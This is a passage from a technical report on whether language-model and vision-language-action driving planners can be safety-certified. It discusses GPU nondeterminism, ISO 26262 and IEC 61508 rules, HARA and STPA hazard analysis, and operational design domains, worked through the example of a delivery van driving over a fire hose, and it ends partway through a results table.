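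Output varies more between types of chip than between runs on the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) tested three language models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with greedy decoding. For 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the chips. On a single type of chip, up to 25% of paired runs differed. The paper's remedy uses the same order of additions in the model's main calculations on every chip. It removed every difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and left one differing problem in the twelfth.

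The van's computer serves no other users, so a developer can keep its batch size constant. But developers run much of their simulation on data-centre GPUs, and the van carries a different chip. *VLG-Drive* (2026) illustrates the possible effect on a planner that uses a vision-language model. Numerical differences shifted its first planned path by a few centimetres. The simulated car then planned from a slightly different view and moved further from its earlier run. The standard deviation of a single drive's score was 12 points out of 100 on one type of GPU and 16 points between types. The average over about 55 drives moved by less than 1.5 points, though a test of that size could miss a shift of several points. Average scores from a data centre may therefore hold on the van's chip even when the result of a particular drive does not.

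Some of the variation in published tests comes from the simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a finding that a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used open simulator, may give inconsistent results because of factors such as bugs and the rendering engine. *Commit2Drive* (2026) compared two runs of MindDrive, a released driving VLA, and found that 149 of 219 routes received the same score both times. This comparison does not separate the planner's variation from the simulator's.

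### Sensitivity and new versions

A perfectly repeatable planner can still react strongly to a modest change in its input. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a robot vision-language-action model trained with one camera set-up. The model succeeded in 91.1% of runs with that set-up but only 16.8% with changed camera views. Training on paired views of the same situation raised success with changed views to about 80%, so developers can reduce sensitivity to changes they anticipate.

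Text inputs can have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standing instructions contained the current date. When a test ran past midnight, the new date alone could change the output on up to 37.6% of problems.

On the road, a planner that is sensitive to small changes in its input looks random, even with a fixed seed. Two passes down the same street never produce identical camera images, so the planner may stop on one pass and not on the next.

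A new version of a model is a different function, even if its architecture stays the same. In the GR00T test, a snapshot taken after 20 passes through the training data averaged about 38%, and one taken after 80 passes did worse, at about 21%. Developers can freeze a version, but any update after approval, such as the release that introduced Waymo's school-bus defect, raises the question of re-approval.

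### What the standards require of software

The development rules for software are in part 6 of ISO 26262 and part 3 of IEC 61508.

ISO 26262-6 covers software development from safety requirements through architecture and unit design to tests of the finished embedded software. The developer must be able to trace the safety requirements to the architecture. ISO 21448 calls traceability only "desirable", according to *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025). The van's developer can trace "do not cross an unprotected hose" to the planner as a whole, but not to anything inside the model.

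Developers must also show that the code behaves as defined. For ASIL B, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) mentions static analysis, which examines code without running it, and tests that together execute every line and every branch. In a conventional planner, a rule about hoses could be a branch, which a test would have to execute. A neural network performs much the same multiplications on every scene, so a few drives can execute nearly all of its code without showing how it responds to hoses.

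Timing is easier to manage. An annex to ISO 26262-6 covers interference between software elements, and teaching slides from the German university FAU (2023) list execution budgets and watchdogs (timers that detect a late program) among the remedies. A planner that writes text before it acts takes longer when it writes more. *VLG-Drive* measured about 3.0 seconds per planning step for VGGDrive, which generates about 99 tokens per step, and 1.1 seconds for its own planner, which generates none. The length of the text can also vary between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 hardware and batch settings and, according to Cooper and colleagues, found that answers to mathematics problems differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. A developer can cap the number of tokens, measure the worst-case time under that cap, and have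 a watchdog trigger a fallback if the planner is late.

*Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) identifies repeatability, traceability and a written justification for every exclusion as what matters most in an audit. An assessor should be able to rerun a test and get the documented result. For a planner that samples its outputs, the developer could record the random seed or define the expected result as a failure rate over many runs.

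### What IEC 61508-3 says about AI

A table of design techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. It does the same for dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. A developer can still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify the exception to the assessor. *AI at work* (2021) notes that Part 7 of the standard even describes AI as an efficient aid to forecasting and correcting faults.

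Safety engineers disagree about what the table covers. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats a model's learning process as a form of dynamic reconfiguration and concludes that learned components cannot directly meet the standards. Braband of Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the assessor TÜV Rheinland argue for a narrower reading in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They think the table concerns AI that reacts to faults in a control system, and they consider AI that performs the control task itself a feature of the system. The narrower reading fits the wording better. A planner that stops learning before it goes on sale neither corrects faults nor reconfigures itself, so the table does not rule it out, but it also gives the planner's developer no guidance.

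The next edition of IEC 61508 will include more on AI. *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from the Albanian standards body DPS, shows that the final draft was ready in June 2026, when the 2010 edition was still the published version. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI into technology classes I to III, roughly by how well existing safety methods can deal with it. The draft of a companion part, also from BSI, covers class II only when combined with a separate AI specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

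### The argument from determinism

The objection to the van's planner runs as follows:

1. An assessor can certify safety software only if it is deterministic.
2. A language-model planner is nondeterministic.
3. Therefore no assessor can certify a language-model planner.

Developers usually run these models as Premise 2 describes, but they can instead fix the seed and the order of arithmetic so that the same recorded input gives the same output. LMSYS and Cooper et al. demonstrated the necessary methods on text models in data centres, where the main drawback was lower speed. The slowdown matters in a vehicle, but it is an engineering problem with known solutions.

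Premise 1 is ambiguous because "deterministic" can mean repeatable or predictable. Software is repeatable if the same recorded input always gives the same output, and predictable if an engineer can say in advance what it will do in new situations, or at least how often it will go wrong. Conventional code is usually both. If a branch does the same thing every time, an engineer can learn a good deal about its later behaviour from one test.

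Repeatability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety in a learned planner. If a van's planner is fully repeatable but drives over a hose every time, it passes any test of repeatability, yet no sensible assessor would accept it. A planner that chooses at random between stopping two metres and three metres short of the hose is nondeterministic, but both outputs are safe.

If premise 1 is about predictability, it is sound. But premise 2 must then mean that the planner is unpredictable, and random sampling does not establish that. For example, people can predict how often a die will show a six even though they cannot repeat a particular roll at will.

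A fixed seed may not make the van safer. Suppose that without a fixed seed, the planner crosses the hose in 1% of runs on one recording. With a fixed seed, it will cross in every run on that recording or in none. But a fleet's vans will meet hoses in different light and from different angles, and the planner may still cross about 1% of them.

### Lessons from random hardware failure

Both standards accept random hardware failures, even in an ASIL D function, if they are rare enough. Braband and Schäbe propose treating AI similarly. They would require the AI to be statistically predictable and count its errors toward the limit on random dangerous failures. If a function may fail dangerously ten times in a billion hours, its developer might allot four of those failures to the planner and six to the electronics.

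Braband and Schäbe illustrate the idea with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. If the measurements in each group follow a known bell curve, an engineer can calculate the error rate. For example, if the dividing line is two standard deviations above the left group's average, about 2.3% of the left objects are sorted as "right". They call this an academic example because it assumes the true distribution is known.

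The comparison with hardware is weaker here because a planner's failure rate depends on the street scenes the van encounters, and nobody knows their distribution. A memory chip fails at a similar rate in any van under similar physical conditions. If a van encounters a fire hose once every 10,000 hours and drives over 1% of them, it drives over one every million hours on average. In a district with ten times as many fires, that rate would be ten times higher with the same planner. The hardware rules show that chance alone does not prevent certification, but the developer still has to find a credible failure rate for the planner.

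### The cost of repeated runs

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a scenario that fails in 1% of runs, a developer needs at least 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, because 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 requires *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

| Failures per run | Chance that one run finds a failure | Runs for a 95% chance |
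|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

At ten minutes per run, 299 runs of one scenario take about 50 hours on a test track. At 30 seconds per run in simulation, 299 runs of each of 10,000 scenarios take nearly 25,000 hours, or a little over ten days on 100 machines. That is expensive but feasible. Testing the same scenarios for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take those machines almost three years.

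Published research tests are far smaller. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark of how well driving VLAs follow instructions, used one seed per track and lists repeated-seed tests as work not done. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) found in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that a fixed seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, so they treat each run as a random draw. They used three traffic seeds for each driving scenario. Three runs have about a 3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Tests this small may be adequate for comparing research models, but not for certifying one.

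A short series of successful runs is weak evidence that a planner is reliable. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after 20 successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 83.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking whether a repair worked can take more runs. A tester needs about 356 independent runs of each version to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the planner is fully repeatable, 299 runs on the same recording give no more evidence than one, so the developer has to vary the scene, for example by changing the light, the angle of the hose and the firefighter's position. Varying the scene is often a better use of the runs anyway. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran a vision-language model three times with greedy decoding and found that its scores varied by less than half a point. The main source of uncertainty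 was the choice of test items.

If developers draw a new scene at random for every run, sampling in the planner requires almost no extra testing. Each run then tests one scene and one draw, and 299 runs still have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure if the average failure rate is 1%. Sampling adds more work when people need to study one particular scene, as in a retest after a repair or the reconstruction of an accident. Investigators who lack the van's seed, or who replay its data on a different chip, may be unable to reproduce the path the van took.

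### Which variation blocks certification

Random sampling and variation in the order of arithmetic operations make certification more expensive but do not prevent it. Developers can remove both sources of variation or measure their effects with more runs. Changes between model versions do not prevent approval of a frozen version either, although each update requires new work.

Sensitivity to small changes in a scene can block certification, because an assessor relies on a test of one hose scene as evidence about similar scenes. That evidence is weaker if the planner treats near-identical scenes differently. For physical changes, developers can measure how quickly performance falls as the change grows. In *VLG-Drive*, an error of one degree in the assumed camera angle lowered the planner's score by less than one point, and an error of three degrees lowered it by about five. Changes of meaning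 are harder to assess because engineers have no such scale for them. For example, the planner should react strongly to rubber ramps that protect a hose, but not at all to a different colour of hose.

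## Hazard analysis for a planner that can misread a scene

Engineers do a hazard analysis early in development to work out how a machine could hurt people. The results help them decide which dangers to design against and which scenes to test. For the van, a useful analysis would have identified fire hoses as a hazard before one burst under a wheel.

Car engineers have two main methods of hazard analysis. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the procedure in ISO 26262, gives each hazard an integrity level. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's accident research at MIT, engineers look for commands that would be unsafe and for reasons a controller might give them.

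### How HARA yields an integrity level

Analysts start by imagining how each of the vehicle's functions could go wrong. Many use HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a technique from the process industries in which a team combines each function with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse".

NHTSA published a worked example in 2018 for automated lane centering, which steers a car along its lane. The analysts applied seven guide words to 24 functions. For the function that calculates the steering correction, the guide word "more than intended" means a correction that is too strong, which can push the car out of its lane. They found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to at least one of five vehicle-level hazards.

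The analysts then pair each hazard with the situations in which it could occur, such as a wet motorway or a street full of pedestrians. ISO 26262 calls each pair a hazardous event, which the analysts rate on three scales. The table paraphrases the standard and its guidance.

| Rating | Severity: worst likely injury | Exposure: how often the situation arises | Controllability: who can avoid the harm |
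|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Practically never | People in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate | Less than once a year | At least 99% of drivers |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | A few times a year | 90% to 99% of drivers |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% of drivers |
| 4 | (not used) | Almost every drive | (not used) |

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Ordinary quality management is enough for a lower total or a zero on any scale. The analysts then write a safety goal for each hazard and assign it the highest ASIL among that hazard's events.

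Exposure measures how often a vehicle is in a situation, regardless of how likely a failure is there. A rating of E4 for motorway driving means only that cars are often on motorways. Separating exposure from the chance of failure makes sense for hardware, because a solder joint can crack on any road.

### The fire hose in a HARA

The hazard is that the van drives over something it must not cross, such as a fire hose. Severity is S3 because a crew inside a burning house may die without water. Controllability is C3 because nobody is on board to brake.

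The exposure rating depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Suppose a van works 3,000 hours a year and meets a charged hose once every 10,000 hours. That is about once every three years, which is E1. The severity, exposure and controllability classes then add up to 7, which gives ASIL A, the lowest level. Another analyst might describe the situation as "the road ahead contains something whose importance is not apparent from its shape", which also covers fallen power cables, fresh concrete and police tape. A van in a large city might meet one of these every month (E3) or on almost every trip (E4), and the same mistake by the same planner would get ASIL C or D. ISO 26262 rules out dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops inappropriately, but it has no rule for how broad a category based on meaning should be.

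The rating also depends on the situation being separate from the failure, but here the hose both triggers the planner's error and makes it dangerous. To rate the van's exposure to misjudged situations in general, an analyst would need to know which scenes the planner misreads, which is what the analysis was meant to find.

In practice, the planner would probably get ASIL D anyway, because it could also steer into pedestrians. NHTSA rated its five lane-centering hazards between ASIL B and ASIL D for systems that keep the driver engaged, and rated all five ASIL D at automation Levels 3 to 5. ASIL D requires the developer to take the strictest precautions against malfunctions, but the planner would get that rating even if there were no fire hoses.

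The SOTIF version of the procedure drops the integrity level. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applied the 2019 preliminary version of ISO 21448 to a Level 3 motorway system and used severity and controllability only as a filter. An event stayed in the analysis if it could injure someone and people could not easily avoid the injury. The hose example clearly meets both conditions. The developer must still estimate how often such scenes occur, but as part of the argument about acceptable risk.

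### Controllability without a driver

Engineers have attempted hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for driverless vehicles since at least 2017, when Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues analysed a vehicle that guards roadworks on motorway hard shoulders, in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. The controllability scale fits such vehicles badly. An assessor may count the reactions of people nearby as well as those of a driver, but a firefighter on the kerb can do little in two seconds. If analysts rate every event C3, the least controllable class, the scale no longer distinguishes a driverless vehicle with an excellent fallback from one with none.

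Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two substitutes. Three of them work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving lorry company owned by Daimler Truck.

Transferability is the vehicle's own ability to hand over from the main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault can cause a hazardous event. Engineers would inject faults and record how long the vehicle took to detect each one, start the fallback, and stop. They would also record where it stopped and how often it succeeded. The class must be based on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so a few successful runs would not be enough to justify a good class.

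Shinde and colleagues also compare the class the design should achieve with the class that tests support in a particular scene. Suppose the van should be able to pull over at the kerb (T1), but parked cars mean it can only stop in its lane (T2). This is a gap of one class, so the developer has to qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the van operates. A gap of two or more classes invalidates the claim for that scene.

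Predictability covers what other people can do. It is the extent to which road users can anticipate the vehicle's movements before they have to commit to their own. Four measures feed into it:

- how usual the vehicle's motion is compared with a reference model of driving in that context
- how clear its intention is to an observer
- whether its signals agree with its motion
- how often it brakes or swerves abruptly without a visible reason

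The worst of the four determines the class. Clarity of intention has a formula:

clarity = 1 − H / log(number of possible intentions)

Here H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the observer's guess. If the firefighter thinks the van is equally likely to stop or continue, clarity is 0. If the firefighter is 90% confident in one of the two, clarity is about 0.53. The correct intention must also become clear in time. If the van will reach the hose in two seconds and the firefighter needs one and a half to react, the van has half a second to make its intention clear.

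The Transferability class sets the initial controllability class, and poor Predictability raises it by one or two steps, up to the maximum of C3.

| | P0 or P1: people can usually anticipate the vehicle | P2: they cannot in some conditions | P3: they cannot in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0: seamless, fully redundant fallback | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| T1: reliable fallback with reduced function | C1 | C2 | C3 |
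| T2: fallback works only in some conditions | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| T3: no achievable fallback | C3 | C3 | C3 |

This is a sensible way to replace the driver with something measurable when the hazard is a fault, but it works poorly for the hose. A fallback starts only when something detects a problem, and in the van nothing has failed. The van could be rated T0 for every fault that engineers inject and still drive over the hose without triggering its fallback. The predictability rating may work better, because a firefighter expects a van to stop for a hose. But the reference model would detect the departure from that expectation only if it had been built with such scenes in mind. Even if the van were rated P3, the table would give C2, "normally controllable", even though nobody present could prevent the accident.

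Shinde and colleagues have partial answers to this. Each class holds only for a declared kind of fault and a declared scene, so an assessor could declare "planner misreads a hose" as a separate case and rate it T3, but only if someone has already thought of hoses. The combined class supplements the official controllability rating and cannot be used to lower an ASIL. A developer may not count the same fallback both to improve controllability and as a safety measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL. Nor may a developer train a planner to score well on the predictability measures and then present the scores as independent evidence.

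The proposal is still a framework without test results. Its thresholds need calibration for each type of vehicle and scene, and the rule for combining the classes is only an example.

### STPA, step by step

STPA treats safety as a control problem, so an analyst can identify possible accidents in which no component fails. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a medical robot and contrasts the method with older ones that look for isolated component failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

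**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which for the van include death or injury (L-1) and damage to property outside the van (L-2). A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The van's designers cannot prevent house fires, so a fire is part of the environment, and the hazard must be a state of the van.

An analyst wording a hazard has to choose between covering every case and being specific enough to help the developer. The *STPA Handbook* advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it makes the definition circular. "The van drives over something it must not cross" has nearly the same flaw. "The van damages or obstructs equipment that emergency crews are using" is better, and inverting it gives a constraint that the van must satisfy, but it no longer covers a cable that powers a field hospital.

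**Control structure.** Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. In the van, the planner sends commands such as "proceed" and "stop" to the motion controller, which drives the wheels and brakes. The planner receives the object list and the van's speed as feedback. A remote operations centre sits above the planner and can halt the van. The developer sits above the centre and releases new software versions. The diagram already shows a weakness, because the firefighter can't command the van directly. A raised hand works only if the planner interprets it correctly, so the developer might add an emergency-stop button on the outside.

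**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Type | Example at the fire hose |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The planner does not command "stop" when an unprotected charged hose lies across the lane |
| Giving the command | The planner commands "proceed" when an unprotected charged hose lies across the lane |
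| Wrong time or order | The planner commands "stop" too late, and the van comes to rest on the hose |
| Ended too soon or held too long | The planner releases "stop" while the hose is still charged |

Finally, the analyst identifies loss scenarios by working backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes. The motion controller might not carry out a correct command, the planner's computer might fail, or the planner might represent the street incorrectly.

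### Where misjudgement fits

In STPA, each controller has a process model, which the *STPA Handbook* describes as its "internal beliefs" about what it controls and about its surroundings. A thermostat's belief is a stored temperature, so the word doesn't imply consciousness. A control algorithm uses the process model to choose commands.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer shuts off the landing thrusters in mid-air because it wrongly determines that the craft has landed. The *STPA Handbook* describes a case closer to the van's. An aircraft's automatic brake controller reads wheel speed, which can briefly drop to zero during anti-skid braking. The reading is correct, but the controller treats it as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, so it does not brake.

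The handbook gives four ways in which a process model can become wrong. The van's planner could have gone wrong in any of them:

- It receives wrong information, for instance if the perception software labels the hose as a shadow.
- It receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it, as in the accident.
- The information arrives too late.
- The information it needs does not exist anywhere in the design.

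The van's object list contains the hose's position and diameter, but not whether it is charged or protected by ramps. A planner that works only from this list cannot tell a hose in use from one that a crew has drained. The developer could add this information to the list or give the planner the camera images. An analyst could discover the omission before anybody drove the van, but a HARA would be unlikely to reveal it.

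The analysis is less precise here for a trained model. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, notes that its steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation for a trained neural network. In the aircraft, an engineer can find the variable that means "stopped", but in a VLA the process model and the control algorithm share the same billions of parameters. If the van crosses the hose, the model may have represented the hose as harmless, or it may have represented it correctly and still produced the wrong trajectory. STPA has a category for each error, but the analyst may be unable to tell which one occurred. The remedies differ, because better information about the hose would not help a planner that already represents it correctly.

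### STPA on systems with language models

Analysts have only recently applied STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The method is attractive because an analyst doesn't have to find a defect to identify a hazard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards. None of the applications to language models below involves a vehicle, but they indicate what such an analysis tends to find.

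In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyzed an app in which a language model recommends hiking trails. They treated the model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or invent facts. From 145 possible losses they identified 50 distinct hazards, including the app recommending trails during hazardous conditions. But the unsafe control actions they examined in detail concerned the people who maintain the app. For example, data scientists might upgrade the model without checking how the new version works with the rest of the system. Such upgrades are a real danger for vehicles too (Waymo's school-bus defect arrived with a software release), but studying them does not identify the conditions in which the model would recommend the wrong trail.

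The results were similar in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to a safety-engineering tool built around a language model. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, instructions that changed between runs, and a report issued with unresolved validation errors. The paper attributes these to the software around the model rather than to any particular model. An analyst could find many of the same hazards in the van, for example if a new planner version were released with old instructions. They would remain even if the developer replaced the model with a much better one.

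In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider office software in which a language model can read files, send messages and call other programs. They propose using STPA to derive safety requirements, then writing these as formal rules that other software can enforce on data flows and sequences of tool calls. A rule might forbid the agent to send an email outside the company after it has read a confidential file. Software can apply this rule without judgement because the file has a label and the email has an address. An equivalent rule for the van would be "do not proceed across a hose that is in use", which software can enforce only if something has already worked out whether the hose is in use.

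In these applications, STPA produced concrete requirements for logging, updates, permissions and human oversight. None of these applications showed that an analyst can predict what a language model will misinterpret, and none measured how many of a system's later failures the analysis had identified in advance.

### Can analysts list the misjudgements?

HARA and STPA both lead to the entry "the planner wrongly treats an object as safe to drive over", but neither lists the objects or the triggering conditions for the error.

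Parts of STPA are exhaustive, but its coverage of contexts depends on which variables and states the analyst chooses. The *STPA Handbook* describes its four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, and NHTSA also enumerated the contexts for each command. For the steering command, one context variable had four possible states and another had two, which makes eight combinations. The analysts checked each combination against six guide words, for a total of 48 cases. An analyst of the van's planner would need a variable for what an object on the road is for, and that variable has no finite set of states.

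Guide words work well on sensors because physics limits the ways a sensor can fail. For a camera to register a hose, light has to travel from the hose through the air and the lens to the chip. At each stage something can block, weaken, distort or swamp the light. An analyst can go through these possibilities in an afternoon. Even for machine learning, the published examples tend to involve this kind of failure. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the guide word "no" to "action" for an underwater robot that drifts in a current. One cause is missing sensor data, and the remedy is a second type of sensor.

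HAZOP also has a guide word that could cover errors of meaning, "other than", but it behaves differently.

| Guide word | Question about the hose | What limits the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Less (light) | Does the camera still register the hose at dusk? | The camera's sensitivity |
| More (light) | Does low sun hide the hose in glare? | The range of brightness the chip can record |
| Part of (the object) | Does the software recognise a hose half hidden by a car? | How much of it is visible |
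| Other than (its use) | What else could the planner take the hose to be for? | Only the analyst's imagination |
| Other than (its state) | Could the planner take a hose in use for an abandoned one? | The analyst's knowledge of firefighting |

An analyst who asks the last question finds the van's error mostly because they already know that crews work with charged hoses. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists this dependence on the team's expertise among HAZOP's general limits, and adds that there is no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field.

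Perception also has the advantage that its output can be checked against a reference. *The missing link* (2021) connects hazards to sequences of camera frames in which the perception software makes an error that can cause a crash in the given scenario. In the van's recording, the software interprets every frame correctly, so a search for such sequences would miss the accident.

Some evidence suggests that meaning is also harder to handle with prompts for a model than with prompts for an analyst. *Vision and Language* (2026) used text prompts to make a vision-language model flag hazards in driving scenes. Prompts for specific categories produced fewer false alarms than a single broad "hazard" prompt. They worked best for hazards that visibly change the whole scene, such as poor visibility, whereas a charged hose changes only a thin strip of the road.

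The difference from sensors is one of degree, though. Engineers cannot test every combination of rain, glare and distance either, but they have a short list of conditions to vary, and analysts have no such list for meaning. Even a physical limit can depend on the manoeuvre. *When and How Severely* (2026), which tests an Alpamayo model with degraded images, opens with the point that a planner may tolerate heavy image noise at a junction and fail with much less while steering around a parked car. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed, who were discussing a motorway system with no language model, thought it unlikely that developers would ever find all unknown hazardous scenarios.

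Analysts can borrow partial lists. Becker and colleagues compiled 210 variables to stimulate brainstorming, drawing partly on the categories US officials use to record fatal crashes. They did not intend the list to be complete, but it helped them identify a trigger that involves misjudgement. Where lane markings are missing, the system may follow a swerving car because it has detected the car correctly but wrongly treats it as a reliable guide. The team found 59 potential triggers related to the system's own limits, which it grouped under sensors, algorithms and the system as a whole, and another 22 related to foreseeable misuse.

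Traffic codes are another source, and in many American states they would have covered the fire hose. Fire services and electricity companies could supply more cases. Such lists would give the van's developer a much better starting point than brainstorming alone, but they include only situations that people thought worth recording. They would omit, for example, the hazard of driving over a wedding dress laid out for a photograph.

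Using STPA, the developer can replace the list of everything the van must not cross with a shorter list of objects it may drive over, such as speed bumps, cable covers and leaves. The van would have to stop for any object on the road that it had not positively identified as safe to drive over. An unfamiliar object would then cause a delay rather than an accident. The van would also stop for flattened cardboard boxes, perhaps several times a day, and block the street while it waited. It would still have to tell a cable cover from a hose, and the rule would not prevent misjudgements of people, such as the planner mistaking an officer's raised palm for a greeting.

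## Operational design domains when conditions depend on meaning

A developer who cannot make the van safe in every scene can restrict the scenes it drives in. Engineers set out these restrictions in the operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions they designed the system for. If the planner drives badly in snow, excluding snow is much easier than improving the planner. Emergency scenes are also an obvious candidate for exclusion, but the van cannot detect that firefighters are at work from a simple measurement such as temperature.

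SAE International's *J3016 202104* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, gives several examples of ODDs. One vehicle drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. A lorry carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only on specified roads and only by day.

### How developers write an ODD

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is the current taxonomy for road vehicles. It is intended mainly for Level 4 systems and for Level 3 systems, where a person must take over when alerted. It sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as road type, lanes, signs, junctions and road surface. Environmental conditions include weather, light, particles in the air and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

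A developer uses these attributes to write statements that include a condition, exclude it, or allow it with a qualification. ISO wants objective boundaries, so the van's developer should give a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour instead of writing "light rain". An ODD for the van might contain these entries:

| Group | Attribute | Entry for the van | How the van could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
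| Scenery | Road type | Residential streets on the approved map | Satellite position and map |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Up to 5 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight only | Clock and light sensor |
| Environmental conditions | Connectivity | Working link to the operations centre | Signal strength |
| Dynamic elements | The van's own speed | Up to 30 km/h, or 20 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors |
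| Added by the developer | Emergency scenes | No active emergency scenes | Interpretation of the scene |

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions in which the vehicle will work. It accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain. For example, any city has fires, even if the van's developer didn't consider them.

### Limiting the tests and stopping the vehicle

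An ODD reduces the number of scenarios that a developer has to test. Four road types, five kinds of weather and three light levels make 60 combinations. If the developer excludes snow, fog and night, 24 remain. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an industry body that standardises data formats, contrasts a low-speed shuttle in a town with a system for dry, divided motorways. The shuttle's tests have to include pedestrians and cyclists, which the motorway system will rarely meet.

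Excluding a condition from the ODD still leaves some testing to do, because ISO also calls for scenarios at the boundary of the ODD and outside it. The van's developer has to show that the van can detect snow, though not that it drives well in it.

The ODD also defines when the vehicle should stop operating. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. SAE leaves part of the detection to the automated system. For example, a system that requires lane markings may continue by other means if they disappear for a short stretch, and it determines when the change is serious enough for a fallback.

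ISO 34503 gives little help here, because its scope excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a system that reaches the border of its ODD and begins the transition is already moving outside it. The van therefore has to detect an emergency scene while it still has room to stop.

An automated car can also meet a danger for which nobody set an ODD boundary. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop. It puts reaching the ODD's limits in one group and reasons the designers never considered in another. A fire hose would belong in the second group if the developer had not thought of emergency scenes at all.

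### Noise limits for Alpamayo R1

Even a simple sensing condition is hard to reduce to one number for a VLA, as Abhinaw Priyadershi and Jelena Frtunikj of NVIDIA show in *When and How Severely*. They tested the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips, degrading the images from all cameras in eight ways: four levels of random noise, two densities of fog, one darkening and one brightening. Running every clip under every condition produced 15,968 clip-perturbation pairs.

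The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the random amount added to each pixel. *Lost in Fog* (2026), the pair's earlier paper on the same clips, describes a σ of 10 as typical of a camera chip and 50 as heavy noise. The tests used values up to 70.

To find a safe limit, Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the recorded car took. They allowed this error to be up to 15% higher than with clean images. Across all clips, the limit was 50. But four of the six scenario types with at least 30 clips stayed within the allowance at 70, so their true limits may be above 70. A single limit of 50 would take the car out of service in scenes it could handle.

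They then measured how far the path in each degraded run departed from the path in the clean run of the same clip. The model's written explanation changed in 5,443 pairs, about a third of the total, and in those pairs the path departed about five times as far on average as in the others. This does not establish whether the explanation affects the path. A statistical model that fits overlapping bell curves to these departures worked best with six curves, which the paper treats as six bands of severity.

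The band averages range from 5.3 to 124.2 metres. These figures aggregate the gaps at all 64 waypoints, so a car in the worst band does not end up 124 metres off course. Two-thirds of the departures fall in the two mildest bands and about 5% in the two worst.

| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit (95% interval) | Changed-explanation failures in the two worst bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
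| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% |
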